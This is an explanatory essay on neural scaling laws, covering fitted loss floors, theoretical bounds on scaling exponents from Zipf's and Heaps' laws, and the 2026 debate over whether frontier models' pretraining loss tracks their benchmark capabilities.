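The ranking of the four collections may still be informative, since texts that split into more parts at each level were also harder to predict. But the collections differ in many other ways. For example, poems have short lines, which tend to produce more divisions, and unusual word combinations, which raise the loss regardless of the tree's shape. A better test would compare texts of the same genre that divide differently.

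## How loss falls with data and model size, and whether it has a floor

Models learn frequent and short patterns before rare and long ones, so we would expect each further fall in loss to take more text than the one before. It does, and the decline is regular enough to fit with a short formula. A scaling law describes the loss as a floor plus a power of the resources that went into training:

L(x) = E + (x₀ / x)^γ.

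Here x is the number of training tokens, the number of parameters or the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), and the formula applies when the other two are plentiful. The loss approaches the floor E as x grows without limit, and the exponent γ determines how fast. Halving the distance to the floor requires multiplying x by 2^(1/γ), which is 4 for γ = 0.5, 32 for γ = 0.2 and about 1,000 for γ = 0.1.

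Several groups have interpreted E as the entropy rate, but their fitted values vary too much to support this. If E were the entropy rate, the power term would be the excess loss, and a fitted curve would separate the two, which a single loss figure combines.

### Adding a floor to the formula

The best-known early scaling laws for language models had no floor. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the losses lay on straight lines, which correspond to pure power laws:

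L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for D training tokens,

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for N parameters.

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss, measured in nats per token, by 5%. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must level off above zero because the entropy of language is positive, but they saw no sign that their models were approaching that limit.

Later that year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the work to images, video and mathematics problems. The curves did bend there, so they added the floor E. For pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the fit against model size gave a floor of 3.12 nats per token and the fit against compute gave 3.13. By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters was only about 4 nats per picture above the floor. For the mathematics problems the two fits agreed less well,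 giving 0.28 and 0.14. The paper fitted no floor for language, because even the largest models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. It also noted that the floor can be interpreted as the entropy of the source only if an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would model the source exactly.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a floor for language. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they trained more than 400 models and described the loss by

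L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^δ,

with one term for the limited size of the model and one for the limited data. Their practical result was about how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, had a lower loss than the earlier Gopher on every part of a varied test collection, although Gopher had four times as many parameters and had used the same compute.

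Their fit gave a floor of 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published plot, fitted the same formula and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. For Chinchilla itself, the two fits give losses of 1.92 and 1.97 nats, which differ by only 3%. But the original fit puts the excess loss above the floor at 0.23 nats and the new one at 0.16, so the original estimate of how much was left to learn is 45% higher.

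### Why the floor is not the entropy of English

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", but entropy depends on the text. BLOOM's loss on tweets was 3.5 times its loss on Python code, so no single floor could fit both. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the same formula to DeepMind's runs on C4 and found a floor of 1.87. This is higher than both figures for DeepMind's own training text, but it exceeds the higher of them by no more than those two figures differ from each other, so the difference could come from either the text or the fitting.

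Loss also depends on how much context the model has. Kaplan and colleagues averaged the loss over windows of 1,024 tokens, and the model predicts the first tokens of each window with almost no context. Even a perfect model's loss would therefore be the average of the conditional entropies at contexts from 0 to 1,023 tokens, which is above the entropy rate. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, the loss of models tested on old books fell by a further 0.08 to 0.11 nats per token when their context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. That is nearly as much as the 0.13 difference between the floors of 1.69 and 1.82.

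A fitted floor also applies only to the training method used to produce the loss curve. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its loss on new text was 3.88 nats with the usual setting for weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, and 3.42 with a much stronger one. Curves fitted to results from these two methods may have different floors.

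The choice of formula can make the largest difference. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula the terms for model size and data simply add up, so going from 100 million to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for every model. Xu and colleagues trained five sizes of model, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text and found that the larger models gained more. A small model cannot make much use of additional text because it has no room for what the text contains. They therefore proposed a formula in which the two limits interact:

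L(N, U) = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

where U is the number of different training tokens and ρ sets how sharply one limit takes over from the other. This formula has as many adjustable numbers as Hoffmann and colleagues' but fitted much better, with a typical error of 0.008 nats against 0.027. It also predicted the runs with 400 million tokens well from the others.

The fitted floor is 0.31 nats per token, about a tenth of a bit per character. For an infinitely large model, the fitted curve is 0.306 + 2.249 / U^0.125, where U is the number of tokens in billions. At 400 million tokens this gives 2.83 nats, about nine times the floor. No measured loss was close to 0.31, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the formula far beyond the data. A formula can predict the next few runs very well and still give an unreliable estimate of the entropy.

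| Fit | Text | Exponent for data | Exponent for parameters | Floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | WebText2 | 0.095 | 0.076 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | DeepMind's training text | 0.285 | 0.339 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | The same runs | 0.366 | 0.348 | 1.82 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023 | C4 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 1.87 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Web text | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

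In the table, low floors occur with small exponents. If the loss L is E + (x₀/x)^γ, where E is the floor, it falls on a log-log plot with a slope of γ × (L − E) / L, the exponent multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. When half of the loss is above the floor, a straight line through nearby points falls with half the true exponent. Measurements over a limited range can therefore fit a high floor with a fast approach almost as well as a low floor with a slow one. An independent prediction of the exponent would help to choose between them.

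### From word frequencies to a scaling law

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) derives limits on the exponents from the statistics of text, in three steps that each require their own assumption.

Under Zipf's law, the approximate rule behind Shannon's estimate of word entropy, the probability of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k^a, with a close to 1. Dębowski takes a to be slightly above 1, so that the probabilities of an unlimited list of words can add up to 1. A word with probability p has probably appeared by the time a text is 1/p tokens long. A text of t tokens therefore contains most of the words with probability above 1/t, and there are about t^(1/a) of these. So the number of different words in a text grows as t^β, with β = 1/a, which is Heaps' law.

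Heaps' law follows most simply from Zipf's law if words are drawn independently. Dębowski proves the part that the rest of the derivation needs under a weaker assumption, that an occurrence of a word does not raise its later probability too much. Real words come in bursts. For example, a surname that appears once in a novel is likely to appear again soon. Dębowski's theorem allows for this, but it then gives a weaker guarantee about how often new words appear.

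Heaps' law concerns the number of words, and Hilberg's hypothesis concerns entropy. To connect them, Dębowski assumes that a text can be losslessly rewritten as a series of references to numbered facts, each with the fact's value. The values must not depend on the order in which the text refers to them, and each must add at least some fixed number of bits given the earlier ones. Every first mention then adds information that could not be predicted from the preceding text, so the text's entropy contains a part that grows at least as fast as t^β, as in Hilberg's hypothesis. This assumption is the most restrictive of the three, and Dębowski calls it "highly idealized".

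A model that has learned from t tokens knows no more than those tokens contain. Its loss on later text is therefore at least the conditional entropy given t tokens, which under Hilberg's hypothesis exceeds the entropy rate by about t^−(1−β). For model size, Dębowski assumes that n parameters hold a number of bits proportional to n. This is roughly reasonable, although a parameter has no fixed capacity. A similar assumption about compute is weaker, and Dębowski says that it probably needs a different kind of mathematics. If the loss follows a scaling law, the result is

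exponent for data ≤ 1 − β,

exponent for parameters ≤ (1 − β) / β.

These are upper limits on the exponents because the theorem gives lower limits on the loss. A badly designed model could learn more slowly, but no model could learn faster. The theorem also concerns the loss at the worst place in the later text, which may not be typical of an ordinary test set.

### A worked case: facts with Zipf frequencies

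The Santa Fe process, in which a text consists of statements about an endless list of yes-or-no facts, satisfies all four laws. It was used earlier to model a single document, whose opening pages reveal facts that help predict later pages. It can also describe training, if the facts are the same in every text and the model learns them from its training data.

With β = 0.8, fact number k comes up with probability 0.218/k^1.25. Suppose a model remembers every statement it has read and knows how often each fact comes up. Its only excess loss is then the 1 bit for the value of a new fact, so the average excess in bits equals the chance that the next statement concerns a new fact, which is close to 1.08/t^0.2 after t statements:

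| Statements read | Excess loss (bits per statement) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 32,000 | 0.14 |
| 1,024,000 | 0.07 |

Halving the excess takes 32 times as much data, compared with only twice as much for a source with a fixed number of unknown parameters, such as the coin of unknown bias. If data are unlimited but the model has room for only the n most common facts, the excess is about 0.87/n^0.25. A model that stores 1,000 facts has an excess of 0.155 bits, and one that stores 16,000 has half that.

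The process also shows that a fit without a floor can be misleading. Even a reader who knows every fact cannot predict which one the next statement will be about, and this uncertainty sets a floor of 8.45 bits per statement. Between 1,000 and 32,000 statements, the total loss falls only from 8.72 to 8.59 bits. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.005, but the excess over the floor shrinks with an exponent of 0.2.

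Two machine learning papers arrived at the same kind of source. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, obtained power laws from a learner that memorises items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Hutter also fitted a power law to the learning curve for classifying words in a 20,469-word stretch of an English book, though the rarest words departed from Zipf's law and so from the curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced the facts with "quanta", which can be facts or skills, and derived the exponents that appear in Dębowski's bounds.

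### Predicted and measured exponents

Takahira and colleagues' compressor gave a Hilberg exponent of about 0.8 for several languages. With that value, the exponents for how fast loss falls are at most 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076, which are consistent with these limits but well below what an efficient learner could achieve.

The missing floor could explain the difference for data. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 4.05 nats at 22 million tokens and 2.09 at 23 billion. If the floor were 1.44 nats, the excess would fall from 2.61 to 0.65, a factor of four for about a thousand times as much data, which gives an exponent of 0.2. That floor is not absurd, since it comes to 0.50 bits per byte at WebText2's 4.2 bytes per token. But a curve with such a floor bends on logarithmic axes, and in the middle of the range it would be 6%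 below the straight line between the two end points. Even a line that split the difference would be off by 3%, while repeating a run with a different random seed changes the loss by less than 1%. Kaplan and colleagues reported no bend at the upper end of their range.

For parameters, subtracting the same floor of 1.44 nats closes only about a third of the gap. The formula gives a loss of 6.93 nats at 768 parameters and 2.30 at 1.5 billion. Subtracting the floor leaves 5.49 and 0.86, which gives an exponent of 0.13. An exponent of 0.25 would need a floor of about 2.2 nats, but Kaplan and colleagues' data formula gives a loss below that, 2.09 nats, at 23 billion tokens.

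The fits with a high floor, by contrast, have data exponents of 0.285 to 0.366, above the limit of 0.2 implied by a Hilberg exponent of 0.8. The lowest of these would be possible only if the Hilberg exponent were no more than 0.72, and the highest only if it were no more than 0.63. It may well be that low, because the value of 0.8 comes from a compressor, and such estimates tend to be too high. The fitted floors may also be too high, which would inflate the data exponents.

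If learning is as efficient as the bounds allow, the exponent for parameters is larger than the one for data. Dębowski points out that Hoffmann and colleagues found this order, while Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite. In Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, however, the exponents are practically equal, at 0.348 and 0.366 with standard errors of 0.02. Dębowski concludes that theory probably cannot account for all the variation between studies.

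### Predicting the exponent from correlations

Dębowski's limits depend on how fast uncertainty falls as a reader sees more text. Cagnetta and colleagues combine this rate with a second measurable one, how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, to predict the data exponent itself.

Suppose that the conditional entropy with n tokens of context exceeds the entropy rate by an amount proportional to n^−η, and that the correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^−κ. In the notation of Hilberg's hypothesis, η is 1 − β. Since chance correlations in a sample of P tokens are about 1/√P, using tokens n places back requires P to be larger than n^(2κ). With P training tokens, the model can therefore use context up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2κ)). If it makes good use of everything within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that more distant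 text would remove, which gives

excess loss ∝ P^−(η / (2κ)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by OpenAI's models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured κ by counting how often pairs of tokens occur at each distance. To estimate η, they trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of text and recorded the loss at each position. They fitted η to the part of the curve at short contexts, where the losses settled as the data grew.

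| Text | η (fall in uncertainty) | κ (fall in correlation) | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much training text should extend the usable context 3.7 times and reduce the excess loss by 35%. Halving the excess loss should take about 40 times as much text on TinyStories and about 140 times as much on WikiText. Both predicted exponents are below η, as Dębowski's limit requires. Learning is slower than the limit allows because the model has to distinguish real correlations from chance ones.

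The measured learning curves agreed with these exponents, within statistical uncertainty, for up to 10 of the first 12 amounts of data on TinyStories and for all 8 on WikiText. A more demanding test used a separate learning curve for each context length. These curves look very different, because the loss at longer contexts starts to fall only when there is more data. But when the researchers divided the amount of data by n^(2κ) and multiplied the loss by n^η, the curves fell on nearly the same line. The match was generally worse when κ or η was outside a narrow range, though a lower κ seemed to work better for one kind of transformer on TinyStories.

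The match is impressive for a formula with no adjustable numbers, but η comes from the losses of transformers much like those whose learning curves it predicts. Cagnetta and colleagues partly address this by showing that a network with a different design and a method that looks up matching strings in the training text give similar values. Another problem is that the formula concerns the excess loss, but the fits of η and the comparison with the learning curves use the total loss, which treats the floor, the entropy rate, as negligible. If English has a substantial entropy rate, the measured η and the measured learning exponent would both be too small, and could still agree with each other.

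The tests cover a small part of the range that matters for large models. The largest training sets let the models use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, the correlations followed one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond, and the prediction used only the short-range one. Another weakness is that κ measures only pairs of tokens, and a learner limited to pairs would never find the pattern in the earlier source whose third bit depends on the two before it. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail for shallow networks, and note that on simple artificial hierarchies one kind of deep network learns faster than the formula allows.

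### Rare facts or deeper structure

A model that only memorises an endless list of unrelated facts has a power-law learning curve, and so does a model that discovers a hierarchy by using longer and longer contexts. A smooth fall in loss, even over many powers of ten, is therefore compatible with both.

Dębowski points out that the arbitrary spellings of words would serve equally well as "facts". A reader has to see an unfamiliar surname spelled out once, but can easily complete it afterwards. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) proves that the number of independent facts a reader can infer from a text is roughly smaller than the number of distinct word-like strings that a PPM compressor finds in it. In Shakespeare's plays, the number of these strings grows approximately as a power of the text's length. The number of facts could therefore keep growing too, but the theorem gives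 only an upper limit, so it does not show that this happens.

Michaud and colleagues showed that average loss can fall smoothly even when networks learn individual tasks abruptly. They trained small networks on 500 tasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular positions of a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. The average loss fell as a power of the network's size, while the loss on any single task stayed high until the network was large enough and then dropped sharply.

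The pattern was less clear in real language models. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss on some tokens fell suddenly at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that many quanta contribute to the same prediction, but acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 confidently predicted tokens by how each would change the model's parameters in training, assuming that tokens in the same group rely on the same skill. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank roughly as a power law with an exponent of 1.24, compared with the 1.08 expected from the scaling of the loss. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so many other exponents would also have fitted.

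*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) combines Zipf frequencies and hierarchy in one artificial source, where symbols build up into larger units level by level and some features are much more common than others. Language probably has both properties, so using the average loss to choose between them is even less promising.

The loss at different context lengths is more informative. If every text draws on the same list of facts, as in the training version of the Santa Fe process, earlier text helps only with facts that the model did not learn in training, so context becomes less useful as the training data grow. If models learn longer patterns as data increase, context becomes more useful. Scheibner and colleagues saw context become more useful across the saved copies of their model. But this would also happen if the model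 only got better at looking up names and numbers from earlier in the text, and the results on key tokens suggest that much of the benefit of distant text comes from such lookup.

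## Loss and capability in frontier models

Most published scaling curves come from models far smaller than the ones people used in 2026, because AI companies rarely disclose the loss of their largest models. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, and on 4 December Anthropic published its own curve. Researchers could then compare the loss of frontier models with what those models can do.

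### OpenAI's record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for loss as a measure of progress. He describes modern AI as training a compressor on a very large body of data, plus various methods that mostly harness the resulting intelligence. On that view, the loss tracks the part of AI development that matters most.

The record gives each base model's loss (log-perplexity, in nats per token) on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. Private code is a good test because OpenAI can keep it out of the training data. Weights & Biases, a machine learning software company, reports that OpenAI relied on such code when it developed GPT-4.5 because public benchmark questions, or close variants of them, often appear in training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.76 at the end of the record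 in 2026.

At a loss of 0.91 nats, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean over the text) is e^−0.91, or 0.40. At 0.76 nats it is 0.47. This difference compounds over a text. On a code file of 1,000 tokens, the total surprisal falls by 150 nats, so the later model gives the file a probability e^150 times higher, or about 10⁶⁵ times. Compressed with the later model, the file takes 137 bytes instead of 164.

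A typical probability of 0.47 averages over easy and hard tokens. Much of any program is almost certain, such as closing brackets and the later letters of a long variable name. If 70% of the tokens have practically no loss, the other 30% account for practically all of it. Their average loss then falls from 3.03 nats to 2.53, which raises their typical probability from 4.8% to 7.9%. These harder tokens could be names that the programmer defined thousands of tokens earlier or the choice of the next step in an algorithm. The average doesn't show which of them the newer models predict better.

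OpenAI's chart also marks abilities along the loss scale. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and Raschka notes that a measure of next-token prediction still correlates well with performance in practice. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on that scale, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A scaling law can forecast the next model's loss, but researchers still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

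The loss fell unevenly, and most of the improvement since GPT-4 came within a single year. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a loss of about 0.876, but the models that followed it had higher losses until GPT-5.5 came close to the same level in 2026.

### The faster fall in 2026

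In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures by release date. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal OpenAI model. With 13 models in all, each line depends on only a few points, and other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

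If compute grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall by fewer nats each year. Under a power law without a floor, the loss falls by the same percentage every year, and if there is a floor, that percentage shrinks too. A measured loss that falls faster over time would therefore have to come from faster growth in compute, better data, better methods or a flaw in the measurement.

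gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2, while outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four. That left time for OpenAI to enlarge its runs in several steps, using computing power it had accumulated. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

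With Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 exponent of 0.076 for parameters, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about nine times as many parameters, with enough data to train them. This is only a rough guide, because the exponent comes from a fit to web text that included no floor on the loss, but it suggests that a large increase in scale could have produced much of the fall without any new method.

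Future models will help to show whether the recent fall in loss came from a backlog of delayed work or a lasting acceleration. The fall of 0.15 nats since GPT-4 averages about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent rate. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow to roughly that average once the delayed work is used up, but it should not slow if better methods are arriving faster than before. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

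Other objections concern the measurement. The figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new vocabulary has about twice as many entries, so its tokens tend to be longer, which raises the loss per token. If they were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 per old token, an improvement of 0.05 nats over GPT-4 that the figures leave out. The figures would then understate the fall in loss before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change can't have caused the fall two years later.

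The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train on more code, which would favour them on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of a set of open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the three correlate strongly. This weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it, because the models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and differences in size alone would produce a strong correlation. A company that doubled the share of code in its training data could still lower its loss on code by more than its loss on prose.

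Ord also suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The main risk is probably that a few files from one company may be unrepresentative, which a larger sample of the same codebase would not fix. Random error is probably a smaller risk, since every model predicts the same files and an easy file helps them all. If two models' surprisals on the same token differ by about 1 nat in either direction, independently from token to token, the difference between their average losses on only 10,000 tokens would have a standard error of 0.01 nats, far smaller than the 2026 fall in loss.

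### Reinforcement learning and loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling paper, replied for Anthropic. Anthropic's loss curve also falls over time. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so we can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation that the break in OpenAI's curve is sharp because of a delay specific to OpenAI.

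Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the loss figure does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Kaplan argues that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities with almost no change in loss.

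The comparison uses AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The research institute Epoch AI publishes ECI, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for a similar index of mathematical ability. A model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

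where b is the difficulty of the question and a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from recorded answers and rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These are some of the figures in Kaplan's comparison, as oaoage reports them:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code (nats per token) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
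| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, which suggests that they share a base model or use very similar ones, and that nearly all of the 15.5 points between them comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the other three, but its index is 12 points below o3's. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

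The table gives the base model's loss, which later reinforcement learning cannot change. The finished model's loss on human text would probably be higher, since Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raises it. Neither loss would reflect the gain in ability from reinforcement learning.

A large gain in capability can leave a model's average loss per token almost unchanged. Suppose a base model solves a mathematics problem once in 50 attempts, and that reinforcement learning raises this to one in two by making every correct solution 25 times as probable. The surprisal of each correct solution then falls by log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits. If a solution is 1,000 tokens long, that is less than 0.005 bits per token, so the loss would barely change even on a test set consisting only of such solutions.

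In this example, the base model could already solve the problem but rarely did. Raschka describes a similar division, in which pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it. The loss figures are consistent with that division but do not prove it. Reinforcement learning may also teach procedures that were practically absent from the base model, and a loss measured before reinforcement learning does not distinguish these cases.

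### Why the indices show no matching break

Reinforcement learning may explain why capability rose while OpenAI's loss stood still. The puzzle is reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell several times faster but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index had a break in its trend.

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on the index. If every reduction of 0.028 nats added 10 points, a fall of 0.156 nats a year would add about 56 points a year. Ivanov cites Epoch's estimate of 16.6 points a year for the frontier trend, which is far lower. Two models are too few to establish how many points a given reduction in loss adds, and the gains per nat may differ at lower losses.

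The choice of scale can't explain the missing break, though. If capability were a smooth function of loss alone, the index would have started rising seven times as fast when the loss began to fall seven times as fast, whatever units the index used, because the function has the same slope just before and just after the break. The index shows no visible change at that point, which is evidence that something besides loss affects it, unless benchmark noise or the small number of models hides the break.

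Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, Techkoll reports. They think progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. ECI and METR's index both let models write as much as they need. The balance between base-model loss and skill at using output tokens has varied over time among OpenAI's models. The researchers present this as a hypothesis in a note that was reviewed less than METR's reports.

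Suppose a coding problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 36% of attempts. If it learns to check its work and catches half of its errors, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the success rate rises to 60%. The model can improve this much without getting better at predicting the next token of someone else's code.

For the index to be smooth, the second factor must have slowed at about the time the first sped up. This need not be a coincidence, because both depend on the same researchers and computing power. A company that shifts effort from reinforcement learning to pretraining might well speed up one and slow the other. If the hypothesis is right, scores on tests that require an immediate answer, with no working, should have risen faster among OpenAI's models from early 2026.

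Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each by how well it predicted later results. ECI, METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, and the index of mathematical ability had all accelerated. Two straight lines described these three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a machine learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, so extra effort during the test helps less. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

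Besides the change in reinforcement learning, the reasoning models used more computing power per answer and began to write out their reasoning, and Epoch can't separate the effects of the three changes. Progress accelerated mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The gains may be smaller elsewhere.

The timing at individual companies also links the acceleration to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 acceleration in ECI came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Many observers attribute this second change to AI tools that help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause could not instead be large-scale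 reinforcement learning, arriving about a year later than at OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's capability trend would have steepened while its loss was flat, and its loss trend would have steepened while capability kept rising at the same pace.

### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Loss predicts scores much better among base models with similar training data. Du (2024) tested models on 12 datasets covering different tasks and languages, and found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. The open models LLaMA and Pythia showed the same relationship. On some tasks, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all those tasks. Performance on other tasks improved even before the loss reached that threshold.

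Loss is a less reliable guide to capability when models are trained on different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, which would have favored models trained on similar text. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and newer architectures and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These figures apply to small training runs, of up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. If data also matter most at larger scales, then OpenAI's record compares models that differ in their training data, the difference Patel and Han wanted to keep from affecting their comparison.

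Ivanov's study, published on 30 November 2026, addresses later training directly. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, each with an ECI score and a published base model. Ivanov measured the base models' losses on text newer than any of their training data, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

ECI = constant + b × loss + c × release date.

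Base-model loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in ECI between models. If two models have equal loss, the one released a year later would score about 6.9 points higher, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so the trend at fixed loss accounts for 52% of their progress, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when web text or other material replaced code. Restricting the analysis to one company's models changed it more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

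The 90% figure is for loss and date together, so we can't read it as the share of capability that loss explains. The models also differ in size by a factor of more than 100, which makes ranking them easier than predicting which of two similar models is better. It is unclear what the date stands for, because it covers better instruction tuning, more skilful use of output tokens and any training aimed at the benchmarks, as well as reinforcement learning. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the regression doesn't capture the jump that Epoch found between models with and without reasoning.

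The remaining half of the trend, about 6.4 points a year, is associated with better prediction of new text. This is substantial evidence that some of the structure that lowers the loss matters for difficult tasks, since the loss would be a poor guide to benchmark scores if it fell only because models learned spelling and stock phrases better. But this is a correlation across models, and larger models both predict better and may learn more from later training. It also does not show which regularities improved the scores.

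Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models to a certain standard. Using such limits to slow progress assumes that loss captures most of what makes a model capable and that companies can't easily distort it. Kaplan objects that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, and that changes to training or to the test format can change the measured loss. Ivanov estimates that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress if the open-weight result applied to the leading companies. As an extreme example of distortion, Ivanov describes a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.
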